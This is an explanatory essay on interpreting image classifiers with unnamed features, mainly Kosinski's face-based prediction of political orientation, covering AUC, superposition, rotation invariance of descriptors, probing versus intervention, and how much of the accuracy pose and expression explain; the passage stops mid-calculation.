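# Interpreting image classifiers whose features have no names: what can and cannot be recovered

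## What does it mean for an image classifier to use a feature nobody can name?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "harmless mole" or "melanoma", or a score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights using examples. Programmers choose the procedure and the examples but don't specify what the program should look for, so a classifier can work well without its makers knowing what in the picture it uses.

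The best-documented cases involve photographs of faces. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, predicted from profile pictures whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, but the properties he could name and measure accounted for only part of his accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, describes "concept bottleneck" models, which base every prediction on a list of concepts that people chose in advance. The face classifiers have no such list, so the rest of their accuracy has to be explained post hoc, meaning after training and without changing how the model works.

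### From photograph to score

Suppose a woman uploads a holiday picture to a dating site. Face-detection software draws a box around her face, and a program crops the picture to that box and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. Kosinski cropped tightly to limit the influence of the background. Each pixel has three colour values, so the face is now a list of 150,528 numbers.

These numbers go into a face-recognition network. Kosinski used the one that Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) built in *VGGFace2*. They collected 3.31 million pictures of celebrities and other public figures from Google Image Search and trained networks to tell 8,631 of those people apart. A network can do this only if pictures of the same person produce similar numbers inside it, even when pose, lighting and age differ. After training, Cao and colleagues set aside the last layer, which picks the identity, and took the 2,048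 numbers from the layer before it. These numbers, rescaled so that their squares add up to one, are the face descriptor. Descriptors are ordinarily used to compare photographs. If two descriptors are close enough, the photographs probably show the same person.

The last step, the readout, is much simpler. Kosinski used logistic regression, which multiplies each number x in the descriptor by a weight w, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

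score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈x₂₀₄₈

He fitted the regression weights on people whose politics he knew, and scored each person with weights fitted on other people. He also tried a neural network in place of the regression, and a simple comparison of each face's average similarity to liberal and to conservative faces. Neither did noticeably better. Whatever in the descriptor predicts politics can therefore be extracted with a weighted sum. The network that produces the descriptor was trained without political labels, which were used only in the step that predicts politics from the descriptor.

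### Scoring the scores

Studies of this kind usually report success as AUC, the share of pairs, one image from each class, that the classifier ranks correctly. Take an invented classifier that guesses from a profile picture whether someone belongs to a gym. Three members get the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Each member forms a pair with each non-member, which makes nine pairs:

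| | Non-member, 0.7 | Non-member, 0.3 | Non-member, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Member, 0.6 | wrong | right | right |
| Member, 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Seven of the nine are in the right order, so the AUC is 78%. A tie counts as half a pair. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which S⁺ is the score of a random image from one class and S⁻ the score of a random image from the other:

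AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and random scores give an AUC of 50%. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms as the cut-off score changes. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short proof that the area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs.

The share of people a classifier labels correctly depends on the cut-off somebody picks, so an AUC of 78% does not mean that the classifier is right about 78% of people. In the gym example, a cut-off of 0.35 gets five of the six people right, 0.5 gets four and 0.65 gets three, but the AUC is the same in each case. The 72% that Kosinski reported for his largest sample, American users of a dating site, is also an AUC and does not mean that 72% of those people were classified correctly.

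### Three things called a feature

The word "feature" is confusing here because writers use it in three senses. It can mean a property of the picture, such as the angle of the head or the size of the chin relative to the rest of the face; a direction in the representation, which is a particular way for the 2,048 numbers to change together; or a trait of the person photographed, such as the actual size of her chin. Kosinski's article uses the word in all three senses: head pose and glasses are facial features, the descriptor sums up a face's "core features", and the shape of the face itself is a stable feature.

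Even researchers who study only the insides of networks have not settled on a definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a unit to. It uses the third without committing to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the representation (a direction is the simplest kind). Under their definition, showing that a feature means something to humans requires separate evidence.

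A "feature" can mean a property of the picture or a property of the person in it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, discusses a much-publicised classifier that was said to detect sexual orientation from dating-site pictures. They point out that holding the camera low makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, though the person's face hasn't changed. A flat image often leaves no way to tell a big chin from a low camera, so "the classifier relies on chin size" could be a claim about anatomy or about camera angle.

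### Four questions about one classifier

To ask what a classifier "sees" is to ask several things at once, and they call for different evidence:

- What information does the image contain?
- What does the representation keep?
- What does the classifier use?
- Why is that property linked to the label in the world?

The invented gym classifier could succeed by using camera height if gym members in its data tended to hold the phone lower.

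Camera height affects how a face looks in a photograph. From below, the nostrils show and the chin looks larger. A researcher could measure these changes without using the classifier, but the measurements wouldn't show whether the descriptor encodes camera height. The network's training rewarded descriptors that stayed the same when the camera moved, so a perfect face recogniser would produce the same 2,048 numbers for a face from every height.

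Descriptors from real face-recognition networks contain much more than identity. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a classifier could read 113 attributes from the descriptors of two widely used networks. For 74 of them, the classifier passed 90% balanced accuracy (accuracy that gives both classes equal weight) on the half of the photographs where it was most confident. Hairstyle, beards, glasses and make-up were among the easiest to read, although a recogniser should disregard them. The paper also reviews earlier studies that found head pose and lighting in descriptors. It cautions that when a classifier cannot read an attribute, the attribute may be absent, the pattern may be too complex for that classifier, or there may be too few examples.

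Camera height may well survive into the descriptor, but the readout doesn't necessarily use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows why with a toy network. The network takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. It then outputs a copy of the second intermediate value. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a named property out of a representation, will recover the sum of the first two inputs without error, since one of the intermediate values is that sum. But if the 5 is overwritten with 100, the output is still 9, so the value the probe recovers has no effect on the output.

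In the gym classifier, for example, a probe might recover camera height from the descriptors almost every time even though the readout gave it no weight and relied on the thickness of people's necks. Joshi and colleagues, who write about language models, treat the ability to decode a property from a representation as an association, and say that only an intervention can establish an effect, meaning that changing the property changes the output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that early work largely assumed that an association implied an effect.

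Suppose, finally, that an intervention has confirmed that camera height moves the score. We still wouldn't know why the gym members' photographs were taken from lower down. Members may hold their phones low because they like to look tall, or they may prop them on a bench between exercises. Or the people who assembled the data may have got the members' pictures from a check-in kiosk with its camera at chest height, in which case the link has nothing to do with gym-goers and the classifier will fail on the next batch of photographs. The pixels, descriptors and weights could be identical in all three cases, so only facts about how the photographs came about can distinguish them.

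The link between camera height and a person's sex can hold on one platform and fail on another. Sedgewick, Flath and Elias (2017), in *Presenting Your Best Self(ie)*, had six raters judge the angle of 557 selfies from the dating application Tinder. Men's selfies were taken from below in 38% of cases and from above in 17%, while women's were taken from below in 17% and from above in 26%. Sedgewick and colleagues attribute this difference to what each sex finds attractive in the other, chiefly height, but habit could produce the same counts. *Nonverbal communication in selfies posted on Instagram* reports that men on that platform avoided the low angle just as women did. If a classifier learned from Tinder selfies to treat a low camera as a sign that the person is male, that rule would be useless on Instagram.

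The essay by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues usefully separates the questions. It argues from optics about what the images contain. It cites an experiment by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, who trained a classifier on the output of the same face-recognition engine. His classifier picked out the right-facing heads among 576 test images without a mistake, so the representation retains head direction. The essay also reports a survey of 8,000 Americans on how grooming and habits correlate with sexual orientation. It doesn't include a test of the original trained classifier, so the conclusion that this classifier used camera angle remains a plausible inference from the other three kinds of evidence.

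### Ways of having no name

A nameable feature is a property of an image that people have a word for and can measure separately, such as head tilt or a smile. People can have a word for a feature without being able to reason about it, as many do with the logarithm of humidity. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) distinguishes "readable" features, which use a vocabulary the user knows, from "understandable" ones, which refer to quantities the user can reason about. Whether a feature has a name also depends on the audience, since a portrait photographer has words for distortions that most sitters notice only as an unflattering picture.

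Sometimes people can see a property but have no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, compare this to the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warmth and cosiness among company for which English has no single term. They concede that a long enough description might capture any concept, but argue that a paragraph is a poor substitute for a word when people want to combine the concept with others or refer to it again. For such a property, the missing name is an inconvenience that a new word could fix, provided people can learn what it refers to.

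A property that people cannot see is a harder case. A camera sensor or a compression program can leave faint regularities across thousands of pixels that are consistent enough for a network to use but invisible to people. Even if someone named such a pattern, the name would not help a viewer find it in the next photograph. Hewitt and colleagues expect some of the gap between human and machine concepts to be permanent for this kind of reason. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that look meaningless to people but alter a model's answer.

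A feature may also lack a name because it combines many small properties, each with an ordinary name. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, one yes-or-no question, whether a woman wears eyeshadow, was enough to rank 63% of lesbian–straight pairs correctly, with ties broken by coin toss. Adding six more, including questions about hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%. Much weaker cues can also add up. Suppose that each cue alone ranks only 52% of pairs correctly, that the cues are independent, and that their values follow bell curves of equal width in both classes. The separation between the classes grows with the square root of the number of cues, so about 135 of them together rank 72% of pairs correctly. Real cues overlap, so a real classifier would need more. Under these assumptions, removing any one of the 135 lowers the share of correctly ranked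 pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a researcher who tested them one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

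## Why can the numbers inside the network not be read one by one?

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the politics readout relies on. She starts with its largest weight, say the one for the 731st of the 2,048 numbers, sorts a few thousand photographs by that number, and looks for something that the faces at the top share. This method works in some networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions units (parts of a network that each output a single number) that respond cleanly to curves in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. There is much less reason to expect this method to work on a face descriptor.

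A face descriptor is a dense representation, which means that most of its entries are active for every image, and each entry mixes several properties. This mixing builds up layer by layer because each unit takes a weighted sum of many outputs from the layer below. A unit near the end of the network therefore draws on edges, shading and texture from all over the face. Training rewards similar descriptors for photographs of the same person, but it does not require any single entry to correspond to a particular property.

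Suppose entry 731 equalled face width plus skin lightness minus eye darkness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 1 could come from a wide face with dark skin and light eyes, a narrow face with light skin and light eyes, or a wide face with light skin and dark eyes. Nobody can work out all three properties from that one number. For *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people under standardised conditions and turned each picture into a descriptor of 256 numbers. The three properties in this example come from their suggestion that a single number might combine skin tone, facial width and eye colour. They meant this as an illustration and did not trace any particular number back to those properties.

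### The same predictions from different numbers

Even a perfect account of the mixture in entry 731 might be an account of something arbitrary. Take an invented descriptor of only two numbers, the first for camera height and the second for the strength of a smile, and a photograph with the values 5 and 10. A readout with the weights 1 and 0 returns 5. It uses camera height and ignores the smile. Now replace the two numbers with two mixtures of them:

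first new number = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11

second new number = −0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 2

The same recipe turns the weights 1 and 0 into 0.6 and −0.8, and the readout is still 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5. The old and new readouts agree on every other photograph too. But neither of the new numbers, 11 and 2, has a name, and both new weights are well away from zero.

The recipe is a rotation. If each photograph is a point on a sheet of graph paper, a rotation turns the axes and leaves the points where they are relative to one another. Write z for the descriptor, w for the weights, w·z for the weighted sum and R for the rotation. Then

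(Rw)·(Rz) = wᵀRᵀRz = w·z

because RᵀR means rotating and then rotating back. The descriptors z and Rz therefore support exactly the same predictions, and with two or more numbers there are infinitely many rotations to choose from. Face recognition works equally well in all of them, since the similarity of two descriptors is also a weighted sum of this kind. Rescaling the list so that its squares add up to one makes no difference either, because a rotation preserves length.

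*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that any reversible linear transformation of a representation, not just a rotation, leaves the model's output unchanged if the next layer's weights undo it. Unlike rotations, some of these transformations change which faces count as similar.

Some facts hold in every coordinate system, such as the angle between the readout's direction and the direction in which descriptors move when the camera goes up. In the example, the readout points exactly along camera height both before and after the rotation. A question about directions can therefore have a definite answer even when a question about the 731st number does not.

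### When the axes do matter

The rotation argument doesn't apply when another part of the network depends on the original axes, as is often the case. Many layers end in a rectifier, which acts on each unit separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. A rectifier turns the pair (3, −4) into (3, 0). If the rotation from the example comes first, the pair becomes (−1.4, −4.8), which the rectifier turns into (0, 0). Because the order of the two steps matters, replacing the axes in a network with rectifiers changes what the network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such axes a "privileged basis".

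Sparsity penalties, which penalize a model for the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, also single out axes. The penalty is 5 for the pair (5, 0) but 7 for the same point in rotated coordinates, (3, −4). Training with this penalty favours axes on which most entries are zero.

The two descriptors in the political studies probably differ in how special their axes are. Both are based on ResNet-50, whose last block of layers ends in a rectifier. The network then averages each unit's output over a grid of image positions. This gives 2,048 numbers that are never negative, so their axes are somewhat special. The 256-number version adds a layer that forms 256 weighted sums of the 2,048. These sums can be negative, and if no rectifier follows them, none of the 256 axes is special. The rotation argument would then apply fully to the 256 numbers used for the standardised photographs, but only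 partly to the 2,048 used for Kosinski's dating-site pictures.

Even a special axis may not have a meaning. Rectifiers push a network somewhat toward lining its features up with single units, but *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that many units in such layers respond to several unrelated things. This may be because the network has more features to store than units.

### Three features in two numbers

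Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three features and two numbers. Call the features glasses, beard and hat, and give each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

- glasses: (1, 0)
- beard: (−0.5, 0.87)
- hat: (−0.5, −0.87)

A photograph's two numbers are the sum of the directions of the features it contains. Neither number stands for a single feature. For example, glasses raise the first number, and beards and hats both lower it. We can recover a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two numbers, with that feature's direction as the weights, and setting any negative result to zero.

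| In the photograph | The two numbers | Glasses reading | Beard reading | Hat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5, set to 0 | −0.5, set to 0 |
| Glasses and beard | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, set to 0 |
| Glasses and a faint beard (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8 | −0.1, set to 0 | −0.7, set to 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature is recovered perfectly. When two are present at full strength, the right pair shows up in the readings, but each at half its true strength. A faint beard next to a full pair of glasses doesn't show up at all, and a photograph with all three features looks the same as one with none. Much of this loss comes from the crude method of reading. As long as at most two features are present, the point in the plane lies on one feature's direction or between two neighbouring ones, so a better procedure could recover which features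 are there and how strong each is.

A plain weighted sum cannot respond to glasses alone. The directions for glasses, beard and hat add up to zero, so their effects on any weighted sum must also add up to zero. If glasses raise the score by 1, beards and hats together must lower it by 1. A regression that learned to predict politics from glasses in this tiny descriptor would also shift its score for bearded men or people in hats, even if beards and hats had nothing to do with politics.

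In training, networks can learn to store more features than they have numbers, at least in very small experiments. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks that compress a list of synthetic features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. In one case, five features of unequal importance had to fit into two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

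The rectifier makes this possible. For a network without one, the paper gives the error to be minimised as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference between them. With three equally important features and two numbers, dropping one feature costs 1. The 120-degree arrangement costs 1.5, because each of its six ordered pairs contributes (−0.5)². Shortening the three directions brings this down to 1 at best, so the network gains nothing by squeezing the third feature in. A rectifier removes the negative readings. When only one feature is present at a time, the 120-degree arrangement then costs nothing, and rare features are mostly present one at a time.

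*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of network: those that represent no more features than they have dimensions, and so can keep every direction at right angles; those that represent more features than dimensions but still leave some out; and those that represent all of them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that interference between two features depends on more than the angle between their directions. They measure it as the product of how much the directions overlap, how often the features occur together, and how strong they are when they do. On this measure, the directions for a left profile and a right profile could overlap considerably without any interference, because one picture of a face never shows both.

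Whether face descriptors work this way is uncertain. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear which of its results carry over to real networks. Its toy networks packed features together only when the features were mostly absent, but every photograph of a face has some head angle, skin tone and jaw width. If the results carry over, hats and eyepatches are better candidates for superposition than jaw width. The same experiments suggest another way for nameless directions to arise. When two features tended to occur together and the network had room for only one, it stored their sum and discarded their difference. A face network that did this with, say, beards and short hair would have a direction for the combination but none for either feature alone.

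Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. They are trained to rewrite a dense representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This approach relies on the directions corresponding to things people can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the usual mathematical conditions don't guarantee this. A representation can split into a few nearly perpendicular directions per image even if none of those directions matches a human concept.

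### Single units in face networks

*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed comparison of single units with the full list of numbers a face-recognition network produces. The team's network had learned from 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people and described each picture with 512 numbers, one per unit. They gave it about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people and kept only random subsets of the 512 units, drawing 50 subsets of each size.

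Very few units were enough to recognise people. The AUC for deciding whether two photographs showed the same person was close to 100% with all 512 units, 95% with 16, 80% with four and 72% with two, and the choice of units made little difference. The units were not copies of one another, since 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size. Gender was harder to recover from a small subset, and viewpoint (how far the head turns to the side) was much harder. With 32 units, guesses about viewpoint were no better than chance.

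| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with all 512 units | AUC near 100% | 91.1% correct | within 7.35 degrees |
| Units that differed measurably with it | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Average share of a unit's variation that it explains | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |

The 69.1% slightly overstates how much of the variation identity explains. With 3,531 people and only about six pictures of each, sorting the pictures into random groups of the same sizes would already "explain" about 16%. The 71.5% for gender is probably also too high, because the test treats several pictures of one woman as if they showed different women. Even after these corrections, a typical unit carries a lot of information about who someone is and only a trace about gender or viewpoint. A readout that combines hundreds of units can still predict gender and viewpoint well.

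Parde and colleagues then looked for better axes using principal component analysis, which rotates the data so that the first new axis captures as much variation as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Identity dominated roughly the first 150 new axes, gender those from 150 to 200, and viewpoint those after 200. Each of the 512 original units overlapped about equally with all three groups of axes. The rotation argument therefore fits this network, because the properties have directions that do not line up with the units. Parde and colleagues conclude that "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other" for the computation. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) pursued the comparison for the same three properties in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*.

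A unit's response to one property can also depend on whose face is in the picture. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) tested which of a network's 320 units gave different values for frontal and profile pictures of the same person. They did this separately for 38 people, each with at least 20 pictures of each view. They expected some units to always distinguish the views and others never to, but the results differed from person to person. The share of units that separated the views was as high as 55% for one person, but less than 10% for George W. Bush and the singer Bono. Someone who studied only pictures of Bush would conclude that most of the units ignore viewpoint, which is false for some other faces.

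*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports a seemingly contrary result. A subset of units in a face-recognition network responded selectively to particular people. These units could also be used to tell new faces apart, and manipulating the network showed that they matter for recognition. Parde and colleagues had anticipated such findings, noting that most units in their own network would seem "tuned" to certain people if a researcher looked only at the strongest responses, although low responses also carry information about identity. The two results are compatible. Even a unit that reliably responds selectively to certain people has no name, because nobody knows which property of their faces activates it.

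### Why a short list of coefficients is not a list of features

A regression can select the numbers that matter for a prediction, but how many it selects depends on the score being predicted and the people included. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Of the 256 numbers, it kept 65 when predicting people's raw political scores, and 46 after the researchers removed the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. For the 436 participants whom three assistants all labelled Caucasian, it kept 24 after they removed the part that age and gender could predict.

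The counts of 24 and 46 depend on the choice of axes, so they don't show how many facial features are related to politics. In the two-number example, a readout that used only camera height had one non-zero weight before the rotation and two afterwards. In a descriptor of 256 numbers, the direction for a single property can have a weight of 1/16 on every number. LASSO's penalty would be 16 for that direction, but only 1 for a direction of the same length along one axis. LASSO therefore tends to select directions that lie close to the axes, and if the axes are arbitrary, the selection is partly arbitrary too. A single number that LASSO keeps may also combine several properties, such as skin tone, facial width and eye colour.

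A zero weight also does not mean that a number is uninformative. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, 16 units drawn at random were enough to recognise people almost as well as all 512, so a regression could drop most of the numbers and still have ample information. The number of nonzero weights also depends on the amount of data. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty on the weights by testing predictions on people left out of the fit, and with fewer people, weak contributions are harder to tell from noise. This may account for some of the drop from 46 to 24.

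Kosinski and colleagues expected the fall from 65 to 46 selected numbers, because the second regression could no longer benefit from demographic information. That explanation is sensible, but it doesn't show that 19 of the numbers encode age, gender and ethnicity, or even that the 46 are among the 65. The published counts come from a fit to the whole sample, while each participant's prediction came from a separate regression on everyone else, which may not have kept the same numbers. To say what the selected numbers have in common, a researcher would still have to compare them with properties measured in the photographs.

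### What a network trained on identity keeps

Such comparisons have also revealed head pose, lighting and expression in descriptors, in addition to the hairstyles and glasses that Terhörst and colleagues found. In the study with the 38 people, Parde and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the descriptors of two networks, using 18,000 pictures at a time and testing on another 6,502. The classifiers estimated how far a head was turned to within 8.06 degrees for one network and 8.59 for the other. They correctly distinguished level heads from raised or lowered ones in 77.0% and 71.5% of cases, and still photographs from video frames in 87.1% and 93.3%.

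These figures have weaknesses. The head angles were estimated by a program rather than measured on the actual heads. Most of the faces were roughly level, so always answering "level" would have been right more than half the time. The researchers also split the data by picture, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. The 2020 study avoided this last problem by testing on people who were not in the classifier's training data. Its error for head turn was no larger, at 7.35 degrees, though it used a different network and different pictures.

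Ordinary photographs leave another doubt, because profile pictures may also differ from frontal ones in lighting or sharpness. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using laser scans of 70 men and 70 women. They rendered each head from five angles under two kinds of lighting, producing 1,400 images, and nothing else varied between images of the same head. Linear classifiers recovered the angle from the 512-number descriptors with an average error of 6.34 degrees, the lighting in 95.21% of cases and the person's gender in 98.21%. A two-dimensional map of the descriptors showed male and female regions containing a cluster for each person. Each cluster was split by lighting, and the views within each half were ordered by angle. The network had recognised people almost perfectly across all of these changes,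 evidently by keeping identity and viewing conditions apart rather than discarding the viewing conditions.

Networks trained to identify faces also retain information about facial expression. Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, found that this information remains when the viewpoint changes. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, tested both whether networks trained on identity retain expression and whether networks trained on expression retain identity. They trained copies of one small network on different tasks: recognising 1,503 people, recognising seven expressions, or sorting pictures of land by type. They then froze the weights and fitted linear readouts on a new set of 70 people, each photographed with all seven expressions. They fitted each readout to pictures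 from two camera angles and tested it on pictures from a third.

| Readout fitted on | Expression correct | Identity correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on identity | 44.4% | 53.8% |
| Network trained on expression | 53.4% | 20.2% |
| Network trained on land pictures | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| Raw pixels | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Guessing | 14.3% | 1.4% |

The identity network was trained without expression labels, yet a readout on its last layers classified more than twice as many expressions correctly as a readout on the raw pixels. Accuracy rose from 17.6% at the first layer to 44.4% by the end of the network. The later layers can't have added information that was missing from the picture, so they must have rearranged the existing information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. A network trained only on expressions also came to represent identity,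 which a readout got right 20.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the two tasks help each other, because a network that can identify which parts of a picture are due to the person can more easily identify which are due to the expression. But the land network, which had never been trained on a face, had a better readout for identity than the expression network (29.6% to 20.2%), so some of what transfers must be general skill at describing images. The explanation has stronger support for expression, where the identity network clearly outperformed the land network. All of these networks were small and used grey images of 48 by 48 pixels, so the percentages are little guide to how much information about expression a VGGFace2 descriptor contains.

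Schwartz and colleagues also compared the five directions that best separated people with the five that best separated expressions. The two sets overlapped less from layer to layer, and less in the networks trained on faces than in the land network. A linear readout on the late layers can therefore respond to expression while being largely unaffected by who the person is. Likewise, if liberals and conservatives smile or hold their heads differently in their profile pictures, a readout fitted to political labels can respond to that difference.

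## What do the analyses of head pose and expression show?

A readout fitted to political labels can respond to smiles and head angles. Kosinski tested how well such nameable features predict politics on their own, measuring head pose, expression, glasses and facial hair in the Facebook pictures he had collected. Predictions from these features ranked 59% of liberal–conservative pairs correctly, compared with 73% for predictions from the face descriptor. He took the gap as a sign that the classifier "employed many more features" than he had measured, but some of the gap is probably due to coarse measurements and the lack of a measure for smiling.

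### A million profile pictures

Kosinski had one picture each of 1,085,795 people. Of these, 977,777 used a dating site in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and 108,018 were American Facebook users who had filled in a personality questionnaire. About half of the dating site's users called themselves liberal or conservative, and he left out the rest, who were mostly centrists and people who did not know. The rule for Facebook users was stricter: the label on their profile had to agree with two answers about how they vote. The classifier therefore only had to separate people who clearly placed themselves on one side, and moderates would probably be harder to classify.

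He used a LASSO logistic regression on VGGFace2 descriptors to tell liberal from conservative faces. The AUC was 72% for the American dating site, 71% for Canada, 70% for the United Kingdom and 73% for Facebook. People get about 55%, a figure he derived from earlier research. In the Facebook sample, a regression on five personality scores from a 100-item questionnaire reached 66%.

Some of this success comes from age, sex and ethnicity, which are visible in a face and differ between liberals and conservatives. Kosinski therefore recomputed the AUC using only pairs of people of the same sex and ethnicity whose ages were within a year. The AUC fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, which he describes as a small drop.

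Percentage points of AUC are an awkward unit for dividing up a classifier's success, however. Suppose that the scores of liberals and conservatives each follow a bell curve and that both curves are equally wide. Let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If we draw one person from each class and subtract one score from the other, the difference averages d and varies √2 times as widely as a single score. The classifier ranks the pair correctly when this difference is positive, so

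AUC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 72% gives a d of 0.82. Kosinski reports 0.83, and rounding explains the difference. When cues are independent within each class, their values of d² add up, so d² is the natural unit for asking what share of the success a cue could supply.

| Sample | AUC, all pairs | AUC, matched pairs | d², all pairs | d², matched pairs | Fall in d² |
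|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site, United States | 72% | 68% | 0.68 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Dating site, Canada | 71% | 68% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 29% |
| Dating site, United Kingdom | 70% | 65% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 46% |
| Facebook, United States | 73% | 71% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 18% |

Measured this way, matching removes between a fifth and almost half of the separation. The published AUCs are whole percentages, so each figure in the last column could be off by up to eight points. Demographics may not explain the whole fall. The British sample has the largest fall, yet its liberals and conservatives were fairly similar: 58% and 52% were women, 73% and 78% were white, and the median ages were 36 and 39. Matching also changes which people the classifier compares, because the most common combinations of age, sex and ethnicity supply most of the matched pairs.

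Kosinski matched people using estimates from Face++, a commercial face-analysis service from Megvii. The estimates agreed with people's stated gender in 96% of cases and with an assistant's ethnicity labels in 88%, but the age estimates correlated only 0.65 with stated age. Badly matched pairs could have kept the AUC artificially high, so he repeated the analysis for 27,023 Facebook pictures using people's stated age and gender and the assistant's ethnicity labels. The result was again 71%. Most of the descriptor's predictive power in the Facebook sample comes from something other than age, gender and ethnicity.

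### Pose and expression without the descriptor

Face++ also estimated three head angles (the turn to the side, the nod up or down, and the tilt toward a shoulder), the probabilities of five expressions, and whether the person wore glasses. Kosinski built his own detector for facial hair by fitting a regression on the descriptors of 10,000 pictures of men that an assistant had labelled. It reached an AUC of 96%. He then predicted politics from these measurements alone, without the descriptors. The AUCs below are his results for Facebook, and the other columns follow from the formula.

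| Predictor | AUC | d | d² | Share of the descriptor's d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial hair or eyewear | 51–52% | 0.04–0.07 | below 0.01 | below 1% |
| Expression | 57% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Head orientation | 58% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 11% |
| All of these together | 59% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Face descriptor | 73% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 100% |

Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and were more likely to show surprise and less likely to show disgust. If the features had been independent, together they would have reached about 61%, so the observed 59% suggests that pose and expression overlap. The figure for facial hair is low partly because only about 36% of these Facebook users were men.

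The nameable features account for about 14% of the squared separation, or between 12% and 16% allowing for rounding. This share depends heavily on the scale, and rises to 39% when measured in percentage points above chance (9 of the descriptor's 23). The squared scale is better for dividing up success, but it requires bell curves of equal width. Most faces probably score near zero for disgust or fear, so the expression scores are unlikely to follow such curves.

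The 73% also includes age, sex and ethnicity, which have names. If we use the 71% for matched pairs instead, the share is 17%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 59% comes from unmatched pairs, where head angle may partly stand in for sex, for example, as camera height did in the Tinder selfies.

The 14% comes from a regression on Face++ scores that does not involve the classifier. It measures how well someone could predict using only these features. The classifier might use all of that information or hardly any of it.

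### Better measurement or more features?

The descriptor contains information about politics that the Face++ scores lack. This information could be about other features, as Kosinski inferred, or about the same features in more detail.

To check the software, Kosinski had two assistants rate pose and expression in 300 of the Facebook pictures. Their averaged ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the Face++ estimates. Suppose that the assistants were right and that the software's scores equal the truth plus random error. The error widens both bell curves without moving their centres, which multiplies d by 0.72. Undoing this gives

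0.32 / 0.72 = 0.45, or an AUC of about 62%

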